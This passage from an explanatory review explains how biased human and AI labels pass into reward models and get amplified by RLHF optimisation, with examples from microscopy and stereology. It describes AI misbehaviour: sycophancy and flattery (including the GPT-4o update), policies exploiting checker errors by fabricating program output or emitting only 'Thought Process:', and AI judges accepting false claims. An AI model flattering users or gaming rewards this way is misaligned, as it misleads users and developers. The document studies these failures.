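2. Each model answers every prompt at least five times.
3. Software measures features such as how early the answer validates the user's feelings and how often it suggests practical help.
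4. Researchers compare the results across models and types of prompt. The hypothesis predicts strong validation on the distressing prompts and little change on the neutral ones.

A planned pilot would apply this to three successive versions of one open model, Tulu 3 8B, to test whether the measurements are reliable. The pilot can't show what causes a model to offer more validation, because GPT-4o, not human raters, judged the new comparisons for one of the training stages, and a model might also offer more validation because its developer wanted it to.

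A better test of the hypothesis would be to check its prediction that a rater's preference for validating answers grows with exposure to distressing content. That requires records of what each rater saw and chose over time, which companies don't publish. Even with the records, researchers would have to separate the effect of exposure from the effect of changes in the tasks.

### When raters disagree and nobody is wrong

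Two raters who disagree about whether a joke is offensive may simply have different standards. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk review several studies of such differences. Maarten Sap and colleagues found that annotators' beliefs and identities influence what they label as toxic. Barbara Plank argues that variation between labels is often information rather than noise. Aida Davani and colleagues showed that models that keep annotators' perspectives separate can do better on subjective tasks than models trained on the majority label.

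The main argument for keeping the variation in labels is that a majority label hides it. If 60% of people find a joke harmless and 40% find it offensive, the joke gets the same "harmless" label as one that offends nobody. A developer who keeps all the labels can train a model to predict the split or how different groups would respond. The split can also reveal a badly worded question.

But raters sometimes disagree because some of them are wrong. If 40% of raters believe that coffee cures depression, a model that learns the 60–40 split has learned how common the belief is, not whether it is true. Giving raters the missing facts and the same definition of the question can help separate mistakes from differences in values. Someone who then changes their answer had probably made a mistake, while a disagreement that persists is more likely to be about values. This test isn't conclusive, because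 people sometimes defend a mistake, and *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback, warns that even groups of experts may disagree.

Keeping the variation in labels doesn't solve the sampling problem. A 60–40 split among crowdworkers describes only the people who signed up for the task. To estimate the split among a chatbot's users, a developer needs a sample in which each user had a known chance of being selected. The developer must also decide whether users are the right people to ask, since the chatbot's answers can affect people who never use it.

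## How a model inherits systematic error from its labels

### Why the best predictor includes the bias

Suppose raters score chatbot answers for accuracy from 0 to 10, and developers train a model to predict the scores. The label for an answer x has three parts:

label = f(x) + b(x) + ε

Here f(x) is the score the answer deserves, b(x) is the amount by which raters overrate or underrate such answers on average, and ε is random error that averages to zero. Training commonly minimises the squared loss, which is the average squared difference between the prediction and the label. For a prediction p it equals

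(p − f(x) − b(x))² + variance of ε

The second term does not depend on the model's prediction. The first is zero when p = f(x) + b(x), so the best predictor gives the average label, which includes the bias.

If answers with invented references deserve a 4 but raters give them a 6 on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points, then predicting 6 gives an average squared error of 4, all of it from the scatter in the ratings. Predicting the correct 4 gives an error of 8, because the 2-point bias adds another 4. More labels would not remove this bias, just as they did not remove the bias in the earlier estimate of factual accuracy.

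Developers usually test a model on labels that they kept out of training. If the same raters supplied those labels, the test does not expose the systematic error, because the model that predicts 6 still has half the loss of the model that predicts 4.

The choice of loss has some effect on how much of the raters' error the model inherits. If training minimises the absolute difference instead of the squared one, the best prediction is the median label, not the mean. Suppose 60% of raters give the answer a 4 and the other 40% are fooled and give it a 9. The mean is 6, but the median is 4, so the mistake doesn't affect the best prediction. If more than half of the raters are fooled, the median becomes 9.

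The same reasoning applies when another AI model supplies the labels. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses training on a few human labels and many labels from an AI "teacher". If training uses only the teacher's labels, the expected squared error of each training step is a squared bias plus a variance divided by the number of labels, so adding labels reduces only the variance term.

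When human and teacher labels are mixed and every label gets the same weight, adding more teacher labels can increase the bias. With 1,000 human labels and 1,000 teacher labels, half of the teacher's bias enters each training step. If the number of teacher labels rises to 99,000 and the human labels stay at 1,000, the share rises to 99%.

These results apply to the best possible predictor. A real model may fail to learn some of b(x), especially if the raters' mistakes follow a complicated pattern. But it may fail to learn some of f(x) for the same reason, and it can probably learn to recognize that an answer has references more easily than it can learn whether they are real.

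### The same result for pairwise preferences

The Bradley-Terry model, which most reward models use, gives the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B as the logistic function, written σ, of the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes training a reward model as logistic regression on the difference between two answers' rewards. Equal rewards give each answer a 50% probability of being picked by the rater, while a lead of 1 gives the higher-reward answer 73% and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. For each choice, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer the rater picked.

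Suppose a share q of raters prefer A, and write d for the model's reward difference. The average loss is

−q log σ(d) − (1 − q) log(1 − σ(d))

Its slope with respect to d is σ(d) − q, so the loss is lowest when σ(d) = q, which means d = ln(q / (1 − q)). The model reproduces the raters' actual rate of choice. If raters add a bias b to the true reward r of each answer before choosing, the fitted difference is

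d = (r_A − r_B) + (b_A − b_B)

Suppose an accurate answer is worth 1.0 and a flattering one 0.5. Unbiased raters would prefer the flattering answer σ(−0.5) = 38% of the time. Raters who add 0.8 for flattery treat that answer as worth 1.3 and prefer it σ(0.3) = 57% of the time. The reward model then learns to score the flattering answer 0.3 higher than the accurate one, though it is worth 0.5 less.

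With few comparisons, the accurate answer may still win by luck. More data make this less likely:

| Comparisons of the two answers | Chance that the accurate answer wins the majority |
|---|---|
| 25 | 23% |
| 101 | 6.5% |
| 1,001 | about one in a million |

Biased raters can make exactly the same choices that unbiased raters would make between an accurate answer worth 1.0 and another worth 1.3. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, the reward represents whatever aspects of the response the annotator is using.

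This doesn't depend on the logistic curve. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* analyses a wider family of models, in which the probability of preference can be any increasing function of the reward difference that treats the two answers symmetrically. In all of them, if the model fits a pair of answers exactly, the answer that wins more than half of the comparisons gets the higher reward. The paper contrasts this with rewards from a program that checks correctness, which would favour agreement with the user only if someone had specified the program wrongly. A reward model can favour agreement even when it has learned its raters' preferences accurately.

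Even small biases change the reward. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that their hypothetical shift from 50% to 53% raises the fitted difference in reward by 0.12. That is a small change for one pair, but if it recurs across many prompts, it consistently favors one style of answer. A 3-point shift has a larger effect when raters are nearly unanimous, with a change from 95% to 98% raising the difference by 0.95.

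The derivation assumes that each answer has one score that explains all of its comparisons. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that human preferences can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, because different qualities decide different comparisons. If each of these wins occurs 60% of the time and raters see the three pairs equally often, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same score. The model also fails to separate different types of rater. According to a result the paper cites, separating them requires rankings of three or more answers. These failures add further errors, but they don't remove a bias that most raters share.

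### When a bias does no harm

If raters overrate every answer by the same amount, b_A − b_B is zero and the bias cancels. It also cancels if the amount varies between prompts, for example if raters are harsh on all medical answers and generous to all poems. Each comparison is between two answers to the same prompt, so the bias affects both equally.

A constant shift is harmless only for comparisons. A developer who wants to know what share of answers are correct needs the true value, and so does a biologist who wants the number of cells in a brain region.

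A bias that varies between answers can leave their order unchanged. With a flattery bonus of 0.4 instead of 0.8, raters treat the flattering answer as worth 0.9, and the accurate one still ranks first. But the same bonus would put a flattering answer worth 0.7 ahead. The bias reverses a ranking only when it exceeds the difference in quality, so a small bias does the most damage among answers of similar quality.

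Learned scores that rank answers correctly are enough for choosing the best answer from a list, but may not be enough for comparing averages. Suppose three answers are worth 1, 2 and 3, but raters exaggerate the quality of the best one, so the learned scores are 1, 2 and 10, which is still the correct order. Suppose also that one chatbot always gives the middle answer, while another gives the best and the worst equally often. Both chatbots' answers are worth 2 on average, but the learned scores average 2 for the first chatbot and 5.5 for the second.

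Random mistakes in pairwise labels also preserve the ranking, but they change the fitted reward. Suppose unbiased raters prefer the accurate answer 62% of the time, and a software fault then swaps 20% of the labels at random. The accurate answer's share becomes 0.8 × 62% + 0.2 × 38% = 57%, so its fitted lead shrinks from 0.5 to 0.3. It stays ahead as long as the fault swaps fewer than half of the labels. The flattery example has nearly the same numbers, but there the flattering answer wins 57% of the time and leads by 0.3.

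*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tested noise of this general kind. It drew 300,000 labels from the Bradley-Terry model, 33.6% of which differed from the noiseless labels. The results followed the same scaling trend as with noiseless labels, though slightly less closely. The paper suggests that more samples are needed for the noise to average out.

### Graded labels that move by one step

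Some datasets record how strongly a rater prefers an answer. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, trained reward models on labels with seven levels, from −3 (significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better). Their method learns the cut-offs that divide reward differences into these levels. If raters all say "better" when they should say "slightly better", training can move the cut-off without changing the rewards, so this exaggeration is another bias that need not do harm.

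To test how well the method works with bad labels, they corrupted a growing share of the training labels, either shifting each by one level or replacing it with one of the seven levels at random. The table gives the resulting accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Share of labels corrupted | Moved one level | Replaced at random |
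|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 0.843 |
| 25% | 0.828 | 0.804 |
| 50% | 0.829 | 0.757 |
| 75% | 0.808 | 0.722 |
| 100% | 0.846 | 0.532 |

Moving every label by one level did no measurable damage, while random labels gradually destroyed the signal. Each label was equally likely to move up or down, so the errors had no consistent direction, apart from a slight pull towards the middle at the ends of the scale. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the cut-offs absorb systematic biases, although Afsharrad and colleagues draw that conclusion and call the one-level moves "systematic shift noise".

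Moving a label by one level also never reverses a preference, since +1 becomes either 0 or +2. Replacing the label with a random one reverses a clear preference three times in seven. The table therefore compares small random errors with large ones.

Testing systematic error would have meant moving each label towards, for example, the longer answer, which would have turned ties into preferences for that answer. The cut-offs couldn't have compensated for this, because they are the same for every pair, while the direction of the shift depends on which answer is longer.

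### The choice-blindness study

Wu's experiment, in which annotators rarely noticed that their choices had been swapped, was the first part of a larger study. Fifty people recruited online each judged 20 pairs of chatbot answers from HH-RLHF. After some choices, participants saw the chosen answer alone on a new page and were asked to explain why they had chosen it. For four pairs per person, the page showed the rejected answer instead, under a heading that said the participant had selected it.

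Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four of their swaps. One participant had chosen an answer that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised it for "specific and accurate information".

The written reasons suggest that participants were not always as blind to the swap as these numbers imply. In 34.5% of the swapped trials, the reason described the answer the participant had chosen. In 21% it described the answer shown in its place, and in 35.5% it was too vague to tell ("Good response. I like it"). Many participants probably remembered what they had liked but did not notice, or did not mention, that the page showed a different answer.

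The experiment is good evidence that annotators don't reliably catch errors in the record of their choices. It is weaker evidence about whether the original choices were right, because the swaps came after participants had chosen. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, which suggests that many of the choices were close.

Wu also tested 15 language models as judges by telling each one that it had chosen the opposite answer. Nine almost always corrected the false statement, while the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of trials. Some of the judges seem to have relied on rereading their own reasons. When those reasons were removed from the conversation and only the choice remained, DeepSeek-R1 accepted 52% of the false statements, up from 1.5%. When the experimenter stated the choice correctly but pressed the judge to reconsider, the median model changed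 its choice 91% of the time.

The third part measured what swapped labels do to a reward model. Wu trained two models, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion, on the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF after swapping some of the labels at random. For the smaller model, the results on 8,552 test pairs with unaltered labels were:

| Labels swapped | Fall in accuracy | Pairs ranked differently from the model trained on unaltered labels |
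|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

Accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the answer that annotators chose. Accuracy hardly fell with 10% of labels swapped, although the model's ranking changed for one pair in nine. About 6% of pairs went from right to wrong and about 5% from wrong to right, so the changes nearly cancelled out. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between training runs.

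The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers shrank much faster. It halved when Wu swapped about 16% of the smaller model's training labels and 33% of the larger model's. Wu treats this as a loss of reward signal that doesn't show up in accuracy. Part of the drop follows mathematically from random swaps, which shrink the fitted gap without changing which answer scores higher, and a smaller gap is the right response to less reliable labels.

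A further test shows more direct harm. Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, selected the answer each reward model scored highest, and scored those selections with the model trained on unaltered labels. The benefit of selection shrank as the share of swapped labels rose, and it was gone at 50%. This was inevitable, because labels swapped half the time contain no information. Yet the 50% model still gave its selected answers higher scores when there were more answers to choose from. Its scores tended to rise with answer length (rank correlation 0.39), so a reward model can favour long answers even when the labels give no reason to.

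Mistakes about close calls, which people are most likely to make, also did more damage than mistakes about clear ones. When Wu swapped the labels on only the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the smaller model changed its ranking of 40% of test pairs, almost as many as when half of all labels were random. Swapping the 30% with the largest gaps changed its ranking of 23%.

Apart from these targeted swaps, the errors in the study were random. Accuracy is an even worse guide when the error is systematic, because random swaps in the training data at least lower accuracy a little. In the flattery example, a reward model that scores the flattering answer higher matches 57% of the raters' choices, while one that scores the accurate answer higher matches 43%. A developer who selects models by their agreement with held-out labels will choose the biased one.

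Large label errors have also gone unnoticed in practice. Wu recounts that a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, affected which answer counted as preferred in nearly half of the examples. Someone found the bug months after release by inspecting the data by hand.

### Models trained on hand-drawn cell nuclei

To measure how much bias a model inherits, researchers need a reference that does not depend on the labelers. In *On the risk of manual annotations in 3D confocal microscopy image segmentation*, Sonneck, Zhao and Chen found one for cell nuclei. Biologists often make nuclei visible by dyeing their DNA. Light spreads as it passes through the microscope, so the dyed nucleus looks blurred and too large, especially along the direction of view, and people who trace its edge draw it too big.

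The cells in this study also carried a fluorescent tag on lamin B1, a protein in the envelope around the nucleus. The envelope is so thin that the spreading of light hardly matters, and it shows where the nucleus ends. The test had three steps:

1. PhD students who knew this kind of image well outlined 560 nuclei in 20 images, seeing only the dye.
2. An algorithm outlined the same nuclei from the tagged envelope, after a person had clicked inside each one.
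3. Sonneck and colleagues trained three types of model on each set of outlines. Every model saw only the dye, and they checked its results against envelope outlines in 18 new images.

The hand-drawn nuclei were 32% too large by volume on average. When the students used a second drawing tool, which showed the cells from the side as well and filled in the outlines between slices, the excess rose to 59%. The models trained on the first set of drawings were also biased:

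| Model | Average excess volume, trained on hand-drawn outlines | Trained on envelope outlines |
|---|---|---|
| EmbedSeg | 29.6% | 4.0% |
| Cellpose | 23.7% | 12.6% |
| StarDist-3D | 17.5% | 15.2% |

In EmbedSeg, the main model in the study, training removed much of the random error in the hand-drawn volumes but kept nearly all of the bias. The hand-drawn volumes were too large by an average of 32%, and the excess varied between nuclei with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. EmbedSeg's volumes were too large by an average of 30%, with a standard deviation of 12 points. The two sets of images contained different nuclei, so the comparison isn't exact.

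The bias carried over into later analysis, where Sonneck and colleagues report errors of more than 30%. They also took eight measures of each nucleus's shape. For the most important one, agreement with the envelope outlines (where 1 is perfect) was 0.38 for the EmbedSeg model trained on drawings and 0.96 for the one trained on envelopes.

A model's own limitations can add to the bias in its labels or partly offset it. Of the other two models, StarDist-3D can only draw certain kinds of shapes, which seems to have limited its accuracy whichever labels it learned from. Cellpose found only 98 of the 292 nuclei in the new images.

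The envelope outlines are not perfect either. The models trained on them had an advantage because the check used outlines of the same kind. If the algorithm draws every envelope too large or too small, the 4% does not include that error. But the error would have to be very large to explain the difference between 4% and 30%.

How much the bias matters depends on what the biologist wants to know. It was harmless for counting, since EmbedSeg found 291 of the 292 nuclei. A 30% excess would also cancel out when measuring whether a drug makes nuclei grow, if the excess were the same before and after treatment. Sonneck and colleagues suggest testing whether it stays the same. If the drug changed how brightly the dye glows, it might also change how large the nuclei look, and the model's measurements could show growth that had not happened.

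### Pooling annotators

The students all saw the same blur and erred in the same direction. Other errors are particular to one person, and pooling several people's labels can reduce them. For *On the objectivity, reliability, and validity of deep learning enabled bioimage analyses* (2020), Segebarth, Griebel and colleagues asked five experts to outline nuclei containing cFOS, a protein that neurons produce after activity, in images of mouse brains. The signal is often faint, and the experts disagreed substantially about which nuclei to include.

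The researchers trained some models on one expert's outlines and others on a consensus that an algorithm estimated from all five experts' outlines. In most cases, the outlines from a model trained on one expert matched that expert's more closely than the experts' outlines matched each other, because the model had learned the expert's personal habits along with the task.

These habits affected the biological results. The researchers used the models to compare mice that stayed in their home cage with mice that returned to a place they knew, where some had received electric shocks. In one part of the hippocampus, every model detected more cFOS-positive nuclei in the mice that had returned. All the consensus models also showed that these nuclei were brighter on average, but none of the four models trained on expert 1's outlines showed a significant increase in brightness. A laboratory relying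 on this expert alone would have reported a different result, and more models trained on the same outlines would have agreed with it.

Combining four consensus models into an ensemble made the results more consistent still. An ensemble averages out the chance differences between training runs.

Segebarth and colleagues had no objective reference for cFOS, so they measured accuracy against the consensus of the five experts, which would include any error they all shared. The study therefore shows that expert 1 differed from the consensus on brightness, but it can't strictly show that this expert was wrong.

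### Trained models in stereology

Stereologists now use trained models to count cells. In *Iterative Deep Learning Based Unbiased Stereology With Human-in-the-Loop*, Alahmari, Goldgof and colleagues (2019) applied a neural network to images of stained neurons from nine mice. The images came from systematic random samples. The network marked the neurons, and a program then applied the counting-frame rule. This cut the time for one brain region from two or three hours to less than half an hour.

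The network's total for a mouse it hadn't seen in training differed from the manual count by 3.16% at first and by 0.41% after three more rounds of training. The published section counts add up to 723 neurons for the network and 727 for the person, a difference of 0.55%, but overcounts in some sections offset undercounts in others. Adding the section differences without regard to sign gives 54 neurons, or 7.4% of the manual total.

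Both percentages measure agreement with a person, and the way the researchers chose the training images made the network likely to inherit that person's mistakes. An older algorithm first marked the neurons in each image, and the researchers used an image for training only if the marks matched the manual count. If the algorithm found a neuron that the person had overlooked, they left the image out. The sampling and the counting frame are still unbiased, but the recognition condition now depends on the network, and therefore on whoever made the original counts.

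Ahmady Phoulady, Goldgof and colleagues, in *Automatic ground truth for deep learning stereology of immunostained neurons and microglia*, found errors in a reference of this kind while testing the older algorithm on microglia, the brain's immune cells. The reference was a set of counts by a moderately experienced person, and they noticed that some of these were inaccurate. An expert then recounted all the cells. Measured against the expert's counts, the algorithm was about 10% more accurate than the first counter. If they had kept the first counts as the reference, every cell that the algorithm found and the first counter missed would have been recorded as the algorithm's mistake.

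## What optimisation does to an error in the target

A biased count of neurons doesn't change the neurons, but training on a biased reward changes the answers being scored. Training moves the policy towards answers with high scores, and an answer can score highly because it is good or because raters overrate answers of its kind. As the policy gives more overrated answers, the average error in its scores can grow even though the reward model stays the same.

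### The policy that training aims for

For each prompt, training looks for the policy π with the highest average reward minus τ times its KL divergence, or drift, from the reference model π_ref. If the policy could take any form at all, the best one would be

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/τ) / Z

Here r(y) is the learned reward of answer y, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If we solve the formula for r and substitute the result into the objective, the objective becomes τ ln Z − τ · KL(π ‖ π*). Only the second term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so π = π* maximises the objective.

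Training therefore multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score. A smaller τ means a weaker penalty and stronger optimisation.

In the flattery example, the accurate answer is worth 1.0 and the flattering one 0.5, but raters add 0.8 for flattery, so the learned rewards are 1.0 and 1.3. Suppose the reference model gives each answer half the time:

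| Policy | Flattering answers | Average true value | Average overrating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| τ = 1 | 57% | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| τ = 0.1 | 95% | 0.52 | 0.76 |

The average learned reward rises from row to row, so a developer who watches only the scores sees steady improvement.

### Which features of the answers spread

The same formula predicts what happens to any feature of the answers. Let g(y) be 1 if answer y has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and write E for an average over the reference model's answers. Under the optimal policy, the average of g is E[g · exp(r/τ)] / E[exp(r/τ)]. Subtracting the original average, E[g], gives

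change in g = Cov(g, exp(r/τ)) / E[exp(r/τ)]

The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, and it is positive when they tend to be high together. If the penalty is strong, exp(r/τ) is close to 1 + r/τ, and the result simplifies to

change in g ≈ Cov(g, r) / τ

The initial drift in a feature's average, per unit of 1/τ, equals the feature's covariance with the learned reward. For a yes-or-no feature with frequency p, this covariance is p(1 − p) times the gap in average reward between answers with and without the feature. In the flattery example it is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.075, which predicts that flattering answers rise from 50% to 57.5% at τ = 1. The exact figure is 57.4%. The approximation only holds for weak optimisation, and at τ = 0.1 it gives an impossible 125%.

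A feature can spread without earning any reward itself. If flattering answers also tend to contain exclamation marks, exclamation marks become more common too.

The true value v of an answer is another feature that can drift. If the learned reward is v plus a bias b, then

Cov(v, r) = Var(v) + Cov(v, b)

The variance is never negative, so weak optimisation lowers the true value only if the bias favours worse answers strongly enough to outweigh the variance. In the example the sum is 0.0625 − 0.1 = −0.0375. If the flattery bonus were 0.4 instead of 0.8, the sum would be +0.0125, and weak optimisation would make the answers better on average even though the target would still be biased.

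### How improvement can turn into decline

Stronger optimisation can reverse an early improvement. Suppose half of the reference model's answers are poor (true value 0), 49% are good (true value 1) and 1% contain impressive fabrications (true value 0). The reward model scores the poor and good answers correctly but gives the fabrications a 2:

| Policy | Fabricated answers | Average learned reward | Average true value |
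|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1% | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| τ = 1 | 4% | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| τ = 0.5 | 12% | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| τ = 0.25 | 52% | 1.51 | 0.47 |
| τ = 0.1 | 99.8% | 2.00 | 0.002 |

Training at first mostly replaces the policy's poor answers with good ones, but later it replaces good answers with fabrications. A developer who checked 100 random answers before training would have a 37% chance of finding no fabrications, which is one reason to repeat the audit as the policy changes.

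### Agreement with users

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* derives the covariance rule and tests it on prompts where the user suggests a wrong answer to a factual question. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and public reward models scored them. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the endorsing answers had the higher average score. The rule predicts that optimisation will make agreement with the user more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

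The researchers optimised by best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. This can be a harsh form of optimisation, because only the order of the scores matters. In the flattery example with N = 4, a flattering answer wins unless all four are accurate, so the user sees flattery 94% of the time. That would be true whether flattering answers scored 0.01 or 0.3 higher than accurate ones.

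Agreement with the user's mistake changed in the predicted direction in both groups of prompts. This is a fairly easy test to pass, because reward scores were used both to sort the prompts and to select the answers, although the answers used for sorting came from a different model. The estimate of 30 to 40% is more informative, because it means that these reward models scored the correction higher on most prompts, so they don't simply reward agreement. Even so, a model trained by RLHF agreed with users' mistakes more often overall than it did before that training.

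The paper also derives the smallest change to the reward that would stop agreement from increasing, which is to subtract a penalty from agreeing answers when the user is wrong. In the flattery example the penalty is 0.3, which brings flattering answers back to 50%. Subtracting the full bias of 0.8 would do better, reducing flattering answers to 38% at τ = 1 and raising the average true value to 0.81, but the developer would have to know the size of the bias. Both corrections also need software that detects agreement, and the policy may learn to exploit that software's mistakes.

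### Over-optimised reward models

A reward model also makes its own errors, because it learns from a limited number of comparisons. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a policy optimises against a reward model with such errors. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans to label 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller reward models on most of these comparisons, then optimised policies against the smaller models.

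The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. For best-of-N sampling, the gain in gold score followed

gain = d × (a − c × d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and c are constants fitted to the data. The gain peaks at d = a/2c and is back to zero at d = a/c. Since the KL divergence is d squared, four times the best amount of drift wipes out the whole gain. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from experiments with N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for N up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve with a slower decline.

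Because the gold score fell, the errors in the learned score must have been related to quality or had extreme values more often than in a normal distribution. If the errors had been independent of quality and both had been normally distributed, the gold score would always have risen along with the learned score, only by less. If quality and error had equal variances, for example, half of any increase in the learned score would have been a real increase in quality.

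Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem. A KL penalty limited the drift, much as stopping the training early did, but gave no better gold score for the same amount of drift. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

Methods that train the policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits the results of these methods, with GPT-4 as the judge. Correcting for answer length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

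More recent work asks how far a developer can safely optimise with a given amount of data. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min{log M, K})

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. The permitted drift should therefore grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. If K is smaller, the policy misses some of the possible improvement, and if K is larger, it risks over-optimising. The experiments used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, with a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold standard, and the predicted dependence on M fitted well. For the smallest reward model, however, plain log M fitted almost equally well.

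Under this law, the gain grows slowly with more data. If the gain is proportional to √(log M), increasing the number of comparisons M from 1,000 to 500,000 raises it by only about 40%. Doubling the gain requires raising M to the fourth power, for example from 1,000 to a trillion.

In all the experiments with a gold model, its score is the truth by definition. If the gold model scored flattery higher, flattery counted as quality. The experiments therefore measure the damage from learning the labels imperfectly, but not the additional damage from biased labels.

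### Errors that a policy can exploit

In mathematics and coding, developers often replace the reward model with an automatic checker, such as a program that compares the final answer with an answer key. Checkers also make mistakes, but they are easier to study than raters because researchers can introduce a known error and see how it affects training. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the damage from checker errors depends less on how often they occur than on whether the policy can learn to trigger them.

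Random errors mostly slow training down. Suppose a checker accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones, at random. Correct answers then receive an average reward of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.2. The difference is 0.6 instead of the 1 that an error-free checker would give, but correct answers are still rewarded more, and no other feature of an answer raises its reward. In one study, a model's accuracy on a mathematics test rose from 5% to 72% even though the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed. With correct rewards it reached 76%. Another model, however, collapsed when the rewards for 30% were reversed.

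Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and systematic errors directly. They trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and altered an otherwise perfect checker:

| Error built into the checker | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes | Slower, with similar final accuracy in most cases |
| Rejects correct answers in a certain format | Slower, because the model first has to drop the format |
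| Accepts answers close to the correct one | Accuracy stops improving too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Accuracy stops improving too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Accuracy collapses |

Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6% with a perfect checker, 64.3% with the "Certainly" error and 0.6% with the "python" error. The "python" error did more damage because a model that mentioned Python tended to write a program and make up its output, while one that opened with "Certainly" still did the sum. The checker accepted the made-up output, so training reinforced it.

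The damage in these cases follows the trigger's initial frequency multiplied by its advantage in reward. This is the covariance rule again, since p(1 − p) times the gap in reward equals p times the amount by which the average reward for answers with the feature exceeds the overall average. The checker's initial error rate doesn't predict the damage. A checker that almost never errs on the untrained model's answers can still cause a collapse, because the model learns to produce the answers the checker gets wrong.

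Models also learn to exploit errors that nobody planted. One AI judge tended to accept answers that began like reasoning, and after a model was trained against it, 94% of the model's outputs were just "Thought Process:". With another judge, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

Other systematic errors give the policy nothing to exploit. Incomplete software tests passed some wrong programs, which inflated the training score but didn't change accuracy on new problems. The error did not grow over 800 training steps. Such errors can still reduce accuracy, however. When researchers replaced correct reference answers with the model's own typical mistakes, average accuracy on five mathematics tests fell by 1.5 points with 10% of the answers replaced and by 9.8 points with all of them.

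The same distinction probably applies to human raters. Any model can exploit a rater's trust in confident answers, because it can learn a confident tone and use it on almost any question. A rater's belief that coffee cures depression is also a systematic error, but a policy can exploit it only when someone asks about that topic, and the policy doesn't choose the questions. This is an extrapolation, because Gupta and Joshi mostly left human preferences out of their review, and 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used models from a single family, Qwen. In the closest experiment they describe, researchers gave an AI judge eight biases. Policies exploited six of them, after between 68 and 478 training steps, and never exploited the other two.

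### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI clearly saw the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

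The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback.

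Under the covariance rule, a modest change in weights could do this, because a feature's covariance with a weighted sum of rewards is the weighted sum of its covariances with each reward. Suppose, using invented numbers, that flattery has a covariance of −0.05 with the primary reward and +0.08 with users' votes. With weights of 80% and 20%, the total is −0.024 and flattery declines. With equal weights, it is +0.015 and flattery spreads. OpenAI has not published the real weights or a test of what each change contributed, and it calls its explanation an early assessment.

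The update also passed most of OpenAI's tests before release:

- The standard evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy.
- In trials with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model.
- Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

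OpenAI released the model because users in the trials liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. The trials relied partly on the same kind of votes that the company had just added to the training. If users reward flattery with a thumbs-up, a more flattering model does better in both training and trials, so the trials were poor evidence against this error. The second laboratory's confirmation of the loss of neurons was poor evidence for the same reason, because it also counted profiles. The expert testers applied a different standard and were the only ones to notice something wrong. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and says it will block a release over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.

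### How well the argument in "AGI Ruin" holds up

*On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a written dialogue about point 20 of *AGI Ruin*, gives a stronger version of Yudkowsky's argument. One participant doubts that slightly wrong ratings could be lethal. The other agrees that small errors are harmless if the ratings are roughly right everywhere, but argues that the ratings are wildly wrong in some situations and that powerful optimisation leads to those situations.

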